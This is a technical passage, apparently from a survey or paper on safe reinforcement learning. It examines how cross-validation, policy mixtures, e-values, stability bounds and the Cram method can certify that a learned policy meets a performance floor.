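Using ten or twenty folds, as is common when the aim is only to estimate performance, leaves little chance of passing the safety test. For example, the slow learner from the previous section produces a candidate with performance 0.60 − 1/√n after n training trajectories. With a floor of 0.50 and a single half split, its candidate passes 52% of the time. With two rotated folds, at least one policy passes about 57% of the time, if the two tests are roughly independent. With five folds, this falls to about 11%, although each policy is slightly better.

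This method works with any valid lower bound, including the clipped concentration inequality of Thomas and colleagues. With their t-test or bootstrap, the guarantee is again only approximate. The correction makes the approximation less reliable, since each test now depends on the most extreme 1% of the distribution instead of 5%.

### Drawing a policy at random for each episode

The user can avoid the correction for K by deploying all K policies together. At the start of each episode, the program draws one of them at random, each with probability 1/K, and follows it until the episode ends. The expected return of this mixture is the average of the K performances:

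J(mixture) = (1/K) × [J(π_1) + … + J(π_K)].

The program has to keep the same policy for the whole episode. Suppose customers visit a website twice and click only if they see the same advertisement both times. One policy always shows A and another always shows B, so both always get the click. If the program instead picked one of them at random for each visit, it would show the same advertisement twice only half the time. Averaging the policies' action probabilities in each state would cause the same problem. A mixture that picks one policy per episode therefore differs from the mixed policies of the 2015 search, which blend two policies at every step.

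The user certifies the mixture by averaging the K fold estimates and subtracting a single margin. Let m = n/K be the number of trajectories in each fold, X̄_k the average estimate for π_k on fold k, and D_k = X̄_k − J(π_k) its error. The proof bounds the probability that the average error D̄ = (D_1 + … + D_K)/K is large.

1. Given the other folds, D_k is the error of an ordinary average of m independent estimates between 0 and 1. The lemma behind Hoeffding's inequality gives E[exp(λD_k)] ≤ exp(λ²/(8m)) for every λ > 0. The limit is the same whatever the other folds contain, so it also holds on average over them.
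2. The exponential function is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards. Its value at an average is therefore never more than the average of its values, so exp(λD̄) ≤ (1/K) × [exp(λD_1) + … + exp(λD_K)].
3. Taking expectations gives E[exp(λD̄)] ≤ exp(λ²/(8m)). The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms are dependent, so the overlap between training sets does no harm.
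4. By Markov's inequality, Pr(D̄ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(λ²/(8m) − λε). The best choice of λ is 4mε, which gives Pr(D̄ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2mε²).

Setting the last expression equal to δ gives ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)). With 200 trajectories per fold, ε is 0.087, the same margin as for a single test on 200 trajectories. The mixture passes if the average of the five fold estimates is at least J_min + 0.087.

*Beating the Hold-Out* (Blum, Kalai and Langford, 1999) introduced this argument for prediction rules. Earlier analyses of cross-validation assumed that the user would train a new rule on all the data, so they needed assumptions about the learning algorithm to connect that rule to the fold results. Blum and colleagues instead use what they call the K-fold hypothesis, which picks one of the K trained rules at random for each new example. They proved that Hoeffding's inequality applies to it as if the user had tested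 one rule on n/K examples. For policies, an episode takes the place of an example.

As in a single test, the margin grows with the range of the estimates. In the earlier example with two visits per customer, importance-weighted returns can reach 2.56, which widens the margin from 0.087 to 0.22. The user can clip the returns at a threshold c fixed in advance, and the bound remains valid with a margin of c times 0.087. The proof does not directly apply to the concentration inequality of Thomas and colleagues, because the margin in that inequality depends on the sample standard deviation. A user who prefers that inequality can compute a lower bound for each fold at level δ/K and average the K bounds. This also certifies the mixture, but it requires the correction for K again.

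The next table compares the chances of success when every policy has the same true performance. The floor is 0.50, and single-trajectory estimates have a standard deviation of 0.3. All three methods train on 800 trajectories and use Hoeffding's margin at δ = 0.05. The figures come from a normal approximation that treats errors in different folds as independent.

| True performance | Single split passes | At least one of five passes at δ/5 | Mixture of five passes |
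|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 11% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 0.58 | 38% | 41% | 25% |
| 0.60 | 74% | 90% | 92% |
| 0.62 | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

The mixture does worst when the policies are only slightly better than the floor. Its estimate averages 1,000 trajectories, so it stays close to the true performance, but the test still uses the margin for 200 trajectories. A policy with performance 0.56 can pass only if its estimate is too high by at least 0.027, which is common with 200 trajectories and rare with 1,000. When the true lead over the floor exceeds the margin, the steadier estimate makes the mixture more likely to pass.

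### A safe average with an unsafe member

The certificate covers only the policies' average performance. If four of the five policies have a performance of 0.65 and the fifth has 0.30, the mixture's performance is 0.58. That meets a floor of 0.50, but one episode in five follows a policy far below it. The average may be all that matters for a website, but doctors in a hospital would have to accept that a random draw assigns a fifth of patients to the bad policy.

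The user also can't draw one policy at the start and keep it, which in this example would mean a 20% chance of deploying the bad policy permanently. The guarantee doesn't cover dropping the policy with the lowest fold score either, because the remaining mixture then depends on the test results. To do either, the user needs a separate bound for each policy at level δ/K. These bounds certify every mixture of the policies that pass.

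Jia, Imai and Li (2024) object in *The Cram Method for Efficient Simultaneous Learning and Evaluation* that cross-validation evaluates a learning algorithm's average performance over several training sets, not the single rule the user wants to deploy. This objection is weaker if the user deploys the mixture, because the average then comes from the same K policies that are in use.

### When the fold errors cancel out

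The margin of 0.087 is for the worst case, in which all five fold estimates are off by the same amount in the same direction, so averaging them doesn't reduce the error. If the 1,000 estimates were independent tests of one fixed policy, the margin would be 0.039.

Blum and colleagues show that this can happen with two folds. The examples are whole numbers, even or odd with equal probability, and the correct label is always 0. A learning algorithm calculates the share p of even numbers in its training data, then predicts p for even numbers and 1 − p for odd ones, so its expected error is always 0.5. If 60% of fold 1 and 70% of fold 2 are even, the rule trained on fold 2 has an error on fold 1 of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. The rule trained on fold 1 has the same error on fold 2, so the second test adds no information.

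They also show that leave-one-out cross-validation can fail in this way, with all n scores equal. They prove that with more than two folds but fewer than n, averaging always reduces the variance compared with a single fold. The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible examples, that the order of the training data doesn't matter, and that a single test is not already perfect. It doesn't give the size of the reduction.

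Later results relate the variance reduction to algorithmic stability, a limit on how much a procedure's output can change when one data point changes. According to *Near-Optimal Bounds for Cross-Validation via Loss Stability* (Kumar, Lokshtanov and colleagues, 2013), Kale, Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2011) showed that K folds can reduce the variance by nearly a factor of K if the algorithm is stable enough. For less stable algorithms, the 2011 result gives a reduction by a factor of only about √K. The 2013 paper replaces the earlier stability measure with a weaker one, called loss stability, and obtains a tighter bound.

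Applied to policies, loss stability concerns the error of a single estimate. Take a policy learned from one set of trajectories, and let e be its importance-weighted return on a fresh trajectory minus its true performance. Now replace one training trajectory, learn again, and compute the new error e′ on the same fresh trajectory. The procedure is γ-loss stable if the expected value of (e − e′)² is at most γ. Kumar and colleagues prove that

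Var(D̄) ≤ Var(D_1)/K + (1 − 1/K)γ.

The first term is the variance if the folds were independent, and the second is the most that dependence between them can add. With a standard deviation of 0.3, a single fold of 200 has variance 0.09/200 = 0.00045, so the first term is 0.00009 for five folds. If replacing one trajectory typically changes the error by 0.01, then γ = 0.0001 and the second term is 0.00008. Dependence nearly doubles the limit on the variance, to 0.00017, but this is still much lower than the variance of one fold.

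This is a bound on variance, so the user needs another step to get a confidence margin. By Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, an error with mean zero and standard deviation σ exceeds 4.36σ with probability at most 0.05. Estimates between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25. With five folds and 1,000 trajectories, the guaranteed margin is therefore

4.36 × √(0.00025 + 0.8γ).

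This is 0.069 if γ = 0 and 0.079 if γ = 0.0001. It is smaller than the margin of 0.087 only if γ is below about 0.00018, which corresponds to a typical change of about 0.013. To approach 0.039, the user would need both a stronger inequality and a very stable procedure. In the limiting case, where the procedure returns the same policy whatever the data, Hoeffding's inequality applies to all 1,000 estimates.

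Few users will know a valid γ. Reinforcement learning often produces policies that take whichever action looks best, and if two actions are nearly tied, one trajectory can switch the choice. The importance weights then change abruptly, even if the true performance hardly changes. Kumar and colleagues construct a similar example, in which the algorithm chooses between two rules with the same expected loss based on a sum over the training data. In that example, cross-validation reduces the variance by only a constant factor, however many folds the user creates. So the fold errors may not cancel even when the policies are equally good. Mixing each policy with a fixed initial policy should make the estimates more stable, because it limits how much one trajectory can change the action probabilities.

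However, an algorithm can do much better than its loss stability suggests. *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger, 2025) studies a rule that always predicts the most common label in its training data. For any number of folds, the 2013 bound guarantees only that the variance is at most of order 1/√n. The paper shows that with three folds the mean squared error is of order 1/n, though it measures this error against the rule trained on all the data instead of the mixture. The 2013 bound is loose because it replaces the covariance between folds with a cruder limit.

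### An approximate interval from all the data

For users who accept an approximate guarantee, Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020) offer a much narrower margin in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*. They prove that, under stability conditions, the cross-validation average is nearly normal for large n, with a standard error of about σ/√n. The resulting interval is for the average true error of the K trained rules, which corresponds to the performance of the mixture. The theorem allows any numerical score that depends on one data point and a training set, so it can in principle cover importance-weighted returns.

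With a standard deviation of 0.3 and 1,000 trajectories, the one-sided margin at δ = 0.05 is 1.645 × 0.3/√1,000, or about 0.016. A t-test on a single fold of 200 trajectories has a margin of 0.035.

The stability condition is strict because loss stability must shrink faster than σ²/n. If the number of folds stays fixed as the dataset grows, a weaker condition is enough, and Bayle and colleagues give an example that satisfies it even though its loss stability is infinite. They warn that the most popular tests based on cross-validation, including the cross-validated t-test, treat dependent estimates as independent and are not guaranteed to be correct. They prefer an approximation over exact concentration bounds because the exact intervals can be much wider. In one regression experiment, the narrowest exact interval was 91 times as wide as their widest approximate one.

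The method was tested on particle physics and flight delay data, where scores have no importance weights. Importance-weighted returns make the normal approximation less reliable, for the same reasons they do in an ordinary t-test.

Policy researchers already use intervals of this width. *Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women* (2022) evaluates rules for assigning applicants to programmes that help women enter technology jobs. Its main analysis uses sample splitting. As a check, it repeats K-fold learning and evaluation 100 times and reports the median estimates and interval limits. The K-fold estimates were similar to those from sample splitting but had smaller standard errors, especially for selective rules that assign few applicants to each programme. However, the K-fold analysis required a stronger assumption about how accurately the learning algorithm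 estimates each programme's effect.

### Testing before training

Blum and colleagues also propose progressive validation, which avoids the dependence between folds by using the data in order. The user learns a rule from a training set, tests it on one held-out example, adds that example to the training set, and repeats the process with the next example. The final rule picks one of these rules at random for each prediction. Hoeffding's inequality then applies as if the user had tested a single rule on all the held-out examples.

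A version for policies can work in batches to save computation. With 1,000 trajectories, the user learns a first policy from 600, tests it on the next 40, adds those 40 to the training data, and learns a second policy from 640. The user continues until ten policies have been tested. The policies train on between 600 and 960 trajectories, 780 on average. Together the tests use 400 trajectories, so the margin for a random mixture of the ten policies is √(3.00/800), or about 0.061. With five rotated folds, each policy trains on 800 trajectories, which is only slightly more, but the margin is 0.087.

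The proof can multiply the exponential terms one after another because each trajectory is still unused when it tests a policy. K-fold rotation has no such order, since folds 1 and 2 each train the policy that the other tests. As with the K-fold mixture, the guarantee for the progressive mixture covers only the average over its policies, and the early ones are likely to be the weakest. Blum and colleagues compared progressive validation with a plain hold-out on an artificial problem where a few extra examples sharply improve the learned rule. Progressive validation had a much lower true error because it could train on most of the examples that the hold-out used only for testing.

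### Why unanimous passes are not enough

A user might hope to avoid the correction for K by running each test at the full level δ and having the algorithm return a policy only if all K policies pass. It seems that the user could then choose any one of them.

This would be correct if the user had fixed the K policies before collecting the data. An error would then occur only if a particular unacceptable policy passed its own test, which has probability at most δ. With rotated folds, the data also determine which policy is unacceptable, and an error can occur through any of the K policies. The union bound therefore gives an upper limit of Kδ on the error probability.

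A contrived example comes close to that limit. Suppose each of five folds has a 5% chance of containing a rare kind of trajectory. If the training folds contain such a trajectory, the procedure finds an acceptable policy, which always passes the safety test. Otherwise it finds an unacceptable policy, which passes only if the test fold contains such a trajectory. Each test is valid at δ = 0.05 because an unacceptable policy passes 5% of the time.

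Suppose that exactly one fold contains the rare kind of trajectory. The four policies trained on that fold are acceptable and pass. The fifth policy, which is tested on it, is unacceptable but also passes. This happens with probability 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or about 20%. If the rare trajectories also give the fifth policy the highest score, a user who picks the highest-scoring policy will return an unacceptable one on about 20% of datasets.

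Two weaker conclusions are still valid at level δ. If the user decides to return π_3 before seeing the data, its own test is enough, and the other four only make the rule stricter. The same holds if the user picks the policy at random, independently of the data. With Hoeffding's bound and equal folds, passing all five tests also certifies the mixture, because if every fold estimate is at least J_min + 0.087, so is their average.

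### Combining evidence with e-values

Another idea is to combine the evidence across folds, so that five moderately good results count together. E-values are convenient for this. An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. By Markov's inequality, the probability that an e-value reaches 1/δ under that hypothesis is at most δ, so we can reject the hypothesis at δ = 0.05 if the e-value is at least 20.

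For the hypothesis that π_k is unacceptable, one e-value is the product

E_k = [1 + λ(X_1 − J_min)] × … × [1 + λ(X_m − J_min)],

where X_1, …, X_m are the importance-weighted returns of π_k on fold k, and λ is a number between 0 and 1/J_min chosen without looking at that fold. With J_min = 0.5 and λ = 1, a return of 0.9 multiplies E_k by 1.4, while a return of 0.2 multiplies it by 0.7. If J(π_k) is below the floor, each factor has an expected value of at most 1, and so does the product, because the trajectories are independent. No factor can be negative, since importance-weighted returns are never negative. The method therefore needs no upper limit on the weights.

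The average of several e-values for one hypothesis is again an e-value, however dependent they are. In the rotated scheme, each E_k has its own hypothesis, so the average supports a weaker conclusion. Let B_k equal 1 if π_k is unacceptable and 0 otherwise. The other folds determine B_k, and given those folds, E_k has an expected value of at most 1 whenever B_k = 1. It follows that E[B_k E_k] ≤ 1 for every k, so the average of the products B_k E_k also has an expected value of at most 1. If all K policies are unacceptable, this average equals the average of the E_k. Therefore

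Pr(all K policies are unacceptable and the average of the E_k is at least 1/δ) ≤ δ.

An average of 20 or more lets the user reject the claim that every policy is unacceptable, but it doesn't identify an acceptable one. Suppose the five e-values are 30, 30, 25, 20 and 15. Their average is 24, so the user can conclude that at least one policy meets the floor. To certify a particular policy chosen from the data, the union bound requires that policy's e-value to reach K/δ = 100, and the largest here is 30.

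Returning the policy with the largest e-value isn't safe either. Suppose one policy is acceptable and always has an e-value of 49. Each of the other four is unacceptable and has an e-value of 51 with probability 1/51 and 0 otherwise, so its expected e-value is 1. The average reaches 20 exactly when at least one of the unacceptable policies gets 51. The largest e-value then belongs to an unacceptable policy, so every policy the algorithm returns is unacceptable. If the four e-values are independent, the algorithm returns a policy with probability 1 − (50/51)⁴, or about 7.6%.

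A rejection doesn't certify the mixture, because one excellent policy can produce a huge e-value while the average performance is below the floor. The proof for the mixture also averages exponential terms, but each term compares a fold's estimate with the true performance of that fold's policy, so its expected value is bounded whether the policy is good or bad. The e-values here compare each estimate with the floor, so the bound on their expected value holds only for unacceptable policies.

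### One hypothesis or K hypotheses

Most statistical rules for combining results from repeated splits apply to a single hypothesis that stays the same in every split. For example, universal inference, a general method for testing statistical models, fits an alternative model on one half of the data. It then divides that model's likelihood on the other half by the highest likelihood that any model allowed by the hypothesis achieves on that same half. This ratio is an e-value. The cross-fitted version repeats the procedure with the halves swapped and averages the two ratios. The average gives a valid test because both ratios measure evidence against the same hypothesis, even though the two alternative models differ.

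p-values can be combined too. A p-value is at most u with probability at most u if the hypothesis is true, and twice the average of several p-values for one hypothesis is a valid p-value whatever their dependence. *SPARK* (2026), a method for checking whether a model fits the data, uses one fold for training and the others for testing, repeats this for every fold, and combines the K p-values with a rule that allows any dependence. This reduces the effect of an unlucky split on the result. Each split trains something different, but the question is always whether the same model fits.

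When the safety test rotates through the folds in safe reinforcement learning, each fold tests a different policy, so the hypothesis changes with the fold. The combined results can show only that at least one of the policies is safe, just as combining trials of five different drugs can show only that at least one of them works. A further complication is that each policy was trained on the data used to test the others.

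In some applications, it is enough to know that an improvement exists. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) examines whether an existing algorithm could be fairer or more accurate. Its method finds a candidate algorithm on the training part of each split, tests it on the rest, and combines the results over several splits so that the answer depends less on one random division. This combination is conservative, so it should generally have less power than a test on a single split. A rejection answers the study's question even if it does not identify which candidate to adopt. In safe reinforcement learning, a rejection could at most justify collecting new trajectories and testing the five policies again at level δ/5.

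## What fold results say about a policy retrained on all the data

Rotating the safety test through the folds can certify the fold policies or a random mixture of them, but each of these policies was trained on only part of the data. A user would often prefer to rerun the procedure on the whole dataset and deploy the result, as Split-Select-Retrain does. But good results on every fold do not certify this retrained policy, because those results come from testing other policies.

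### A procedure that passes on every fold

Suppose a user has 1,000 trajectories, a performance floor of 0.50 and a baseline policy with performance 0.80. The learning procedure returns the baseline policy when given fewer than 1,000 trajectories, and otherwise returns a harmful policy with performance 0.10. In five-fold cross-validation, each round trains on 800 trajectories, so all five fold policies are the baseline policy. All five will almost certainly pass, even at level δ/5, where Hoeffding's margin is 0.107. The user then retrains on all 1,000 trajectories and deploys the harmful policy.

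Stricter tests or more folds would not help. A second procedure, which returns the baseline policy at every dataset size, produces exactly the same fold results. Any rule that uses only fold results must therefore treat the two retrained policies alike, although one is harmful.

The policy that an ordinary procedure produces can also change abruptly as the data grow. Suppose a procedure ignores any treatment that appears in fewer than ten trajectories, and a harmful treatment appears in exactly ten, all of which happened to end well. The retrained policy may then give this treatment to everyone. In cross-validation, the procedure ignores the treatment in any round where the held-out fold contains at least one of the ten trajectories. With five folds, every fold contains at least one a little over half of the time, and then none of the fold policies uses the treatment.

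### What would link the folds to the retrained policy

The user needs to know how much the policy's true performance can change when the training data grows from 800 to 1,000 trajectories, and one option is to assume a limit. If adding one trajectory never changes true performance by more than β, adding a whole fold changes it by at most nβ/K, which is 0.04 when β = 0.0002. If the user can certify the average performance of the five fold policies with a margin of 0.087, they can then certify the retrained policy with a margin of 0.087 + 0.04 = 0.127.

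The loss stability from the previous section is not enough to show that fold results carry over to the retrained policy. It concerns replacing one trajectory in a dataset of fixed size, and the procedure in the first example is perfectly stable in that sense with 800 trajectories. Loss stability also subtracts each policy's true performance before comparing scores, so it does not measure the changes in true performance that matter here.

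The user can also measure the change instead of assuming a limit. Let ε_k be the largest difference, in any state, between the probabilities that the retrained policy and π_k give to the same set of actions. If the two policies draw their actions from shared random numbers, they can make the same choice with probability at least 1 − ε_k at each step, for as long as their episodes agree. Over T steps, the episodes differ with probability at most Tε_k. For returns between 0 and 1, the two performances therefore differ by at most Tε_k, and

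J(retrained policy) ≥ J(mixture) − T × (average of the ε_k).

This holds for any learning procedure, so the exact guarantee for the mixture also applies to the retrained policy, with a wider margin. With 20 steps and an average ε_k of 0.001, the margin grows by 0.02. Few policies are that similar. If a policy always takes the action that looks best, adding one fold of data can change its choice in some state, which makes ε_k equal to 1 and the bound useless. Mixing every policy with the same initial policy keeps ε_k at or below α, but limiting the increase to 0.02 this way would require an α of 0.001, and the resulting policy would hardly differ from the initial one.

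### What the cross-validated average estimates

A cross-validated average could be an estimate of three different quantities:

- the performance of the policy retrained on all the data;
- the average performance of the K fold policies;
- the expected performance of the learning procedure, averaged over all the datasets of the training size that the user might have collected.

*A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) treats the second and third as the possible targets and develops central limit theorems for them. It does not treat the retrained policy as a target.

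Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that in least-squares regression with normally distributed noise and fixed inputs, the average over folds is statistically independent of the true error of the model retrained on all the data. The true error depends on the fitted coefficients, while the average depends only on the residuals, which are independent of those coefficients in this setting. Cross-validation on a second dataset with the same inputs but new outcomes would therefore be just as informative about the first model.

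The difference between the targets matters most when a model has many inputs relative to the amount of data. If the number of inputs grows in proportion to the dataset, the correlation between the cross-validation estimate and the retrained model's error tends to zero. With a fixed number of inputs, the targets converge so quickly that the difference hardly matters. The theorem covers linear regression, not policies, but it rules out any general claim that cross-validation measures the retrained model's error.

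Even knowing the procedure's expected performance exactly would not satisfy the safety requirement, because a good average can include bad policies, as it can in the mixture. If performance ranges from 0 to 1 and the floor is 0.50, Markov's inequality guarantees at most a 5% probability of an unacceptable policy only when the expected performance is at least 0.975.

In *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, Luo and Barber (2024) show that evaluating one fitted model is easy with enough held-out data, but evaluating the algorithm that produced it is fundamentally hard with limited data. Assuming stability does not remove this difficulty unless the algorithm is so stable that its fitted models are essentially nonrandom. Retraining a policy on all the data leaves none held out, so the easier evaluation is unavailable.

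The same distinction applies to treatment rules, which assign treatment based on a patient's characteristics. *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules* (Imai and Li, 2019) uses cross-validation to learn several rules and evaluate them on the same data. Jia and colleagues, who include Imai and Li, object that cross-validation evaluates the learning algorithm and not a single rule, and they extend this objection to the 2019 method.

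### How uncertain the average is

A user who does want the procedure's expected performance still needs a margin of error, and the usual formula makes it too narrow. It wrongly treats the n held-out scores as independent. As Bates and colleagues explain, Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) showed that the true variance depends on three numbers. Let v be the variance of one score, c₁ the covariance between two scores in the same fold, and c₂ the covariance between scores in different folds. The variance of the average is

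v/n + c₁ × (n/K − 1)/n + c₂ × (n − n/K)/n.

The usual formula keeps only the first term. Suppose there are 1,000 trajectories in five folds, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, and both covariances are 0.0001, a correlation of about 0.1%. The first term is 0.00009 and the other two add 0.00010, so the variance is more than twice what the usual formula gives. Tiny covariances matter this much because there are nearly a million ordered pairs of scores, and each pair adds one.

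Bengio and Grandvalet also proved that one run of cross-validation cannot give an unbiased estimate of this variance without further assumptions. Intuitively, if the dependence raises all the scores together, they look like the scores of a better procedure.

Bates and colleagues simulated a classification problem with 90 observations and 1,000 features, using ten folds. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to meet the 10% target. This is a hard case, with far more features than observations, but a safety test with a similar flaw would be wrong about three times as often as permitted.

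Bates and colleagues' remedy is nested cross-validation, which repeats cross-validation on many subsamples to measure how far its estimates typically are from the true error. The resulting intervals are for the error of the model retrained on all the data, and in many of their examples they had approximately correct coverage. But this method also trains models only on subsets, so it would fail for the procedure that turns harmful at 1,000 trajectories. Bates and colleagues also consider refitting on all the data after a single split. For linear regression, they find that this makes the intervals slightly too narrow even in large samples, though not enough to matter in practice.

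*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) gives an exact formula that separates a data point's effect as a test case from its effect as training data. At a given training size, all schemes have the same variance from sampling the data and differ only in the noise from the random splits. K-fold cross-validation holds out every trajectory exactly once. With five random 80/20 splits, about 33% of the trajectories are never held out and about 26% are held out more than once, which adds noise. To a first approximation, K-fold cross-validation therefore has the lowest possible variance, and that variance does not depend on K.

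The simulations of Nie and colleagues, in which five random halves did at least as well as five folds, don't contradict this, because the formula compares schemes with the same training size and halves train on less data than folds do. The formula also covers only scores that are averages over data points, which excludes the weighted importance sampling that Nie and colleagues used on several problems.

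Large-sample theory can supply a confidence interval if the procedure is stable enough. Austern and Zhou, in *Asymptotics of Cross-Validation* (2020), prove that the cross-validation average is nearly normal around the procedure's expected performance, and O'Connell and Speiser note that the variance in this result includes the differences between fitted models. As Bayle and colleagues summarise these demanding conditions, the algorithm must ignore the order of its training data, and the mean squared change in a score when one training point changes must shrink faster than 1/n. The combined effect of changing two points must shrink faster still.

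The interval of Bayle and colleagues needs weaker conditions, partly because it estimates a different quantity, the average performance of the K policies trained during cross-validation. Under a further stability condition, which O'Connell and Speiser attribute to Lei (2025), this average and the procedure's expected performance coincide in large samples. Neither interval estimates the performance of the policy retrained on all the data.

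### The Cram method

Jia and colleagues designed the Cram method to evaluate the single policy learned from all the data. The name refers to cram schools, where students alternate between new material and practice tests. The method applies to problems with one decision per person, such as whether to treat a patient, and requires known treatment probabilities.

1. Divide the people at random into M batches. Let π_0 be the baseline policy.
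2. For t = 1, …, M − 1, learn a policy π_t from the first t batches.
3. Each time, use the remaining M − t batches to estimate the change in performance, J(π_t) − J(π_{t−1}).
4. Learn the final policy π_M from all M batches. Estimate its improvement over the baseline policy by adding up the M − 1 estimated changes.

Let e be the probability that the experiment would treat a given person, and Y that person's outcome. The estimate in step 3 is an average over the remaining people. A treated person contributes

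(Y/e) × [π_t(x) − π_{t−1}(x)],

where π(x) is the probability that the policy treats someone with characteristics x. An untreated person contributes the same expression with −Y/(1 − e) in place of Y/e. If the two policies agree about a person, the contribution is zero.

Each estimate is unbiased because both policies depend only on the first t batches, so data from people in the other batches did not influence either policy. When the changes are added, the values of the intermediate policies cancel. For example, [J(π_1) − J(π_0)] + [J(π_2) − J(π_1)] = J(π_2) − J(π_0).

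### An example with four batches

Suppose an experiment treated each of 1,000 patients with probability 0.5. The outcome is 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise, and about half of the patients recovered. The patients are split into four batches of 250.

| Policy | Learned from | Change tested on | Patients whose treatment changes | Estimated change in performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_1 | Batch 1 | Batches 2–4 (750 patients) | 40% | +0.06 |
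| π_2 | Batches 1–2 | Batches 3–4 (500 patients) | 10% | +0.03 |
| π_3 | Batches 1–3 | Batch 4 (250 patients) | 4% | +0.01 |
| π_4 | Batches 1–4 | No data left | Unknown | None |

The estimated improvement of π_4 over the baseline policy is 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.10.

To find the margin, note that a patient whose treatment changes contributes 2 or −2 after a recovery and 0 otherwise. The variance of one patient's contribution is therefore about twice the share of patients whose treatment changes, or 0.80, 0.20 and 0.08 in the three steps. If each step changes the treatment of different patients, the variance of the sum is about

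0.80/750 + 0.20/500 + 0.08/250 = 0.0018,

which gives a standard error of 0.042. A single split that learns π_3 from 750 patients and compares it with the baseline policy on the other 250 has a variance of 1.08/250, or 0.0043, and a standard error of 0.066.

Suppose the floor is the baseline policy's own performance and both methods estimate an improvement of 0.10. At δ = 0.05, the normal approximation gives a lower bound of 0.030 for Cram and −0.008 for the single split, so only the Cram estimate passes. Cram is more precise because it tests the largest change on the most patients and only a small change on the last batch alone.

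### The missing last change

The sum in the example is really an estimate for π_3. Cram leaves out the change from π_3 to π_4 because no data remain to test it. With only two batches, this amounts to testing a policy on a half split, retraining on everything and assigning the old estimate to the new policy. Cram also fails on the procedure that returns the baseline policy from fewer than 1,000 trajectories, because every estimated change is zero and the harmful change is the last one, which Cram leaves out.

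Jia and colleagues rule this out with a stabilisation condition. Let Q_t be the average absolute difference between the treatment probabilities under π_t and π_{t−1}. For some η > 0 and all large t, Q_t must be at most a constant divided by t^(1+η). The sum of these changes is then finite, so the policies converge. If Q_t were of order 1/t, they might never converge, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound.

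In the four-batch example, the changes of 40%, 10% and 4% roughly follow 0.4/t². If the pattern continues, π_4 will treat 2.5% of patients differently from π_3. This could lower the recovery rate by at most 0.025, slightly less than the lower bound of 0.030. A user could check the 2.5% by comparing the two policies' choices on new patients' records, without waiting for outcomes.

A simpler solution is to deploy π_3. In the simulations of Jia and colleagues, the missing change gave Cram a small negative bias, which disappeared when they treated the second-to-last policy as the final one. With their 20 batches, that policy is trained on all but 5% of the data.

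For learning algorithms that might not stabilize, Jia and colleagues provide a modified version that blends each new policy with the previous one, giving the new one a weight of p_t = min(C/t^(1+η), 1). They recommend constants that leave the algorithm unmodified for at least 80% of the data. The blending resembles the mixed policies of the 2015 search. Methods that add noise to the selection also limit how much the data can change the result.

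This modification guarantees that the stabilisation condition holds, but it does little to limit the last change to the policy on a real dataset, because the condition limits the changes only as the number of batches grows to infinity. With 20 batches, η = 0.1 and no blending before batch 17, the final policy still gives a weight of (16/20)^1.1, or 78%, to whatever the algorithm learned last.

The guarantee is asymptotic, so with a fixed dataset the error probability is only approximately δ. Jia and colleagues prove that, as the number of batches grows, the estimation error becomes nearly normal and their variance estimate becomes accurate. They assume that the policies converge to something other than the baseline policy.

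An exact bound is possible if the user deploys the second-to-last policy, but without a stability assumption it is no better than testing that policy on the last batch alone. A worst-case bound has to allow for the learning algorithm making its largest change just before the last batch. With four batches, a Hoeffding-type margin for the Cram estimate is about 17% wider than the margin for testing the second-to-last policy, π_3, on the last batch.

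### Simulations and a cancer trial

Jia and colleagues tested Cram on 77 simulated data-generating processes from a 2016 data challenge. Each has 58 patient characteristics, one binary treatment and a continuous outcome. They compared Cram with a single split of 80% for learning and 20% for testing, and repeated each simulation 3,000 times. The table shows averages over all 77 processes for five learning algorithms. S-learners predict the outcome from the treatment and the patient's characteristics, while M-learners predict the treatment effect directly.

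| Learning algorithm | Standard error, Cram | Standard error, split | Reduction | Cram interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-learner, linear regression | 0.725 | 1.268 | 43% | 94.8% |
| S-learner, neural network | 0.764 | 1.261 | 39% | 94.8% |
| M-learner, linear regression | 0.817 | 1.160 | 30% | 94.7% |
| M-learner, neural network | 0.984 | 1.176 | 16% | 94.1% |
| Causal forest | 0.709 | 1.337 | 47% | 94.9% |

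The paper claims that Cram reduces the standard error by more than 40% across all five processes and a broad range of learning algorithms, but the paper's averages support this for only two of them. Coverage is good for all five processes and close to the single split's, which ranges from 94.6% to 94.9%. The policies learned with Cram were also slightly better, by 0.3% to 1.8%.

The reduction in standard error depends on the split Cram is compared with. Against a 60/40 split, it was smaller, and in a few settings Cram had the larger standard error. Thomas and colleagues hold back 80% of their data for testing. Having four times as much test data would roughly halve the standard errors of the 80/20 split, to between 0.58 and 0.67, below Cram's for every algorithm. Cram's advantage over such a split would be that it learns from all the data instead of only a fifth.

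Jia and colleagues also reanalysed a trial of oestrogen treatment in 502 men with advanced prostate cancer. They learned a policy for choosing which patients to treat and compared it with giving everyone a placebo. Using Cram, they estimated a survival gain of 7.8 months (90% interval 0.5 to 15.0), compared with 3.9 months (−7.0 to 14.8) using an 80/20 split. The lower end of a 90% interval is a lower bound at δ = 0.05, so with the placebo policy as the floor, Cram would have returned its policy and the split would have returned No Solution Found. The trial cannot show which answer was right, because nobody knows how either policy would perform on new patients.

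### From one decision to whole trajectories

A newer version of Cram covers data that a learning program collected itself. *Cramming Contextual Bandits for On-policy Statistical Evaluation* (Jia, Imai and Li, 2025) studies programs that see a person's characteristics, take one action, observe the reward and update their policy. The paper proves that several common linear algorithms of this kind satisfy a stability condition. In its experiments, Cram reduced the standard error by about 40% compared with off-policy evaluation. CRAN, the main archive of R packages, has software for both versions and for evaluating prediction models. Both versions for policies assume one decision at a time.

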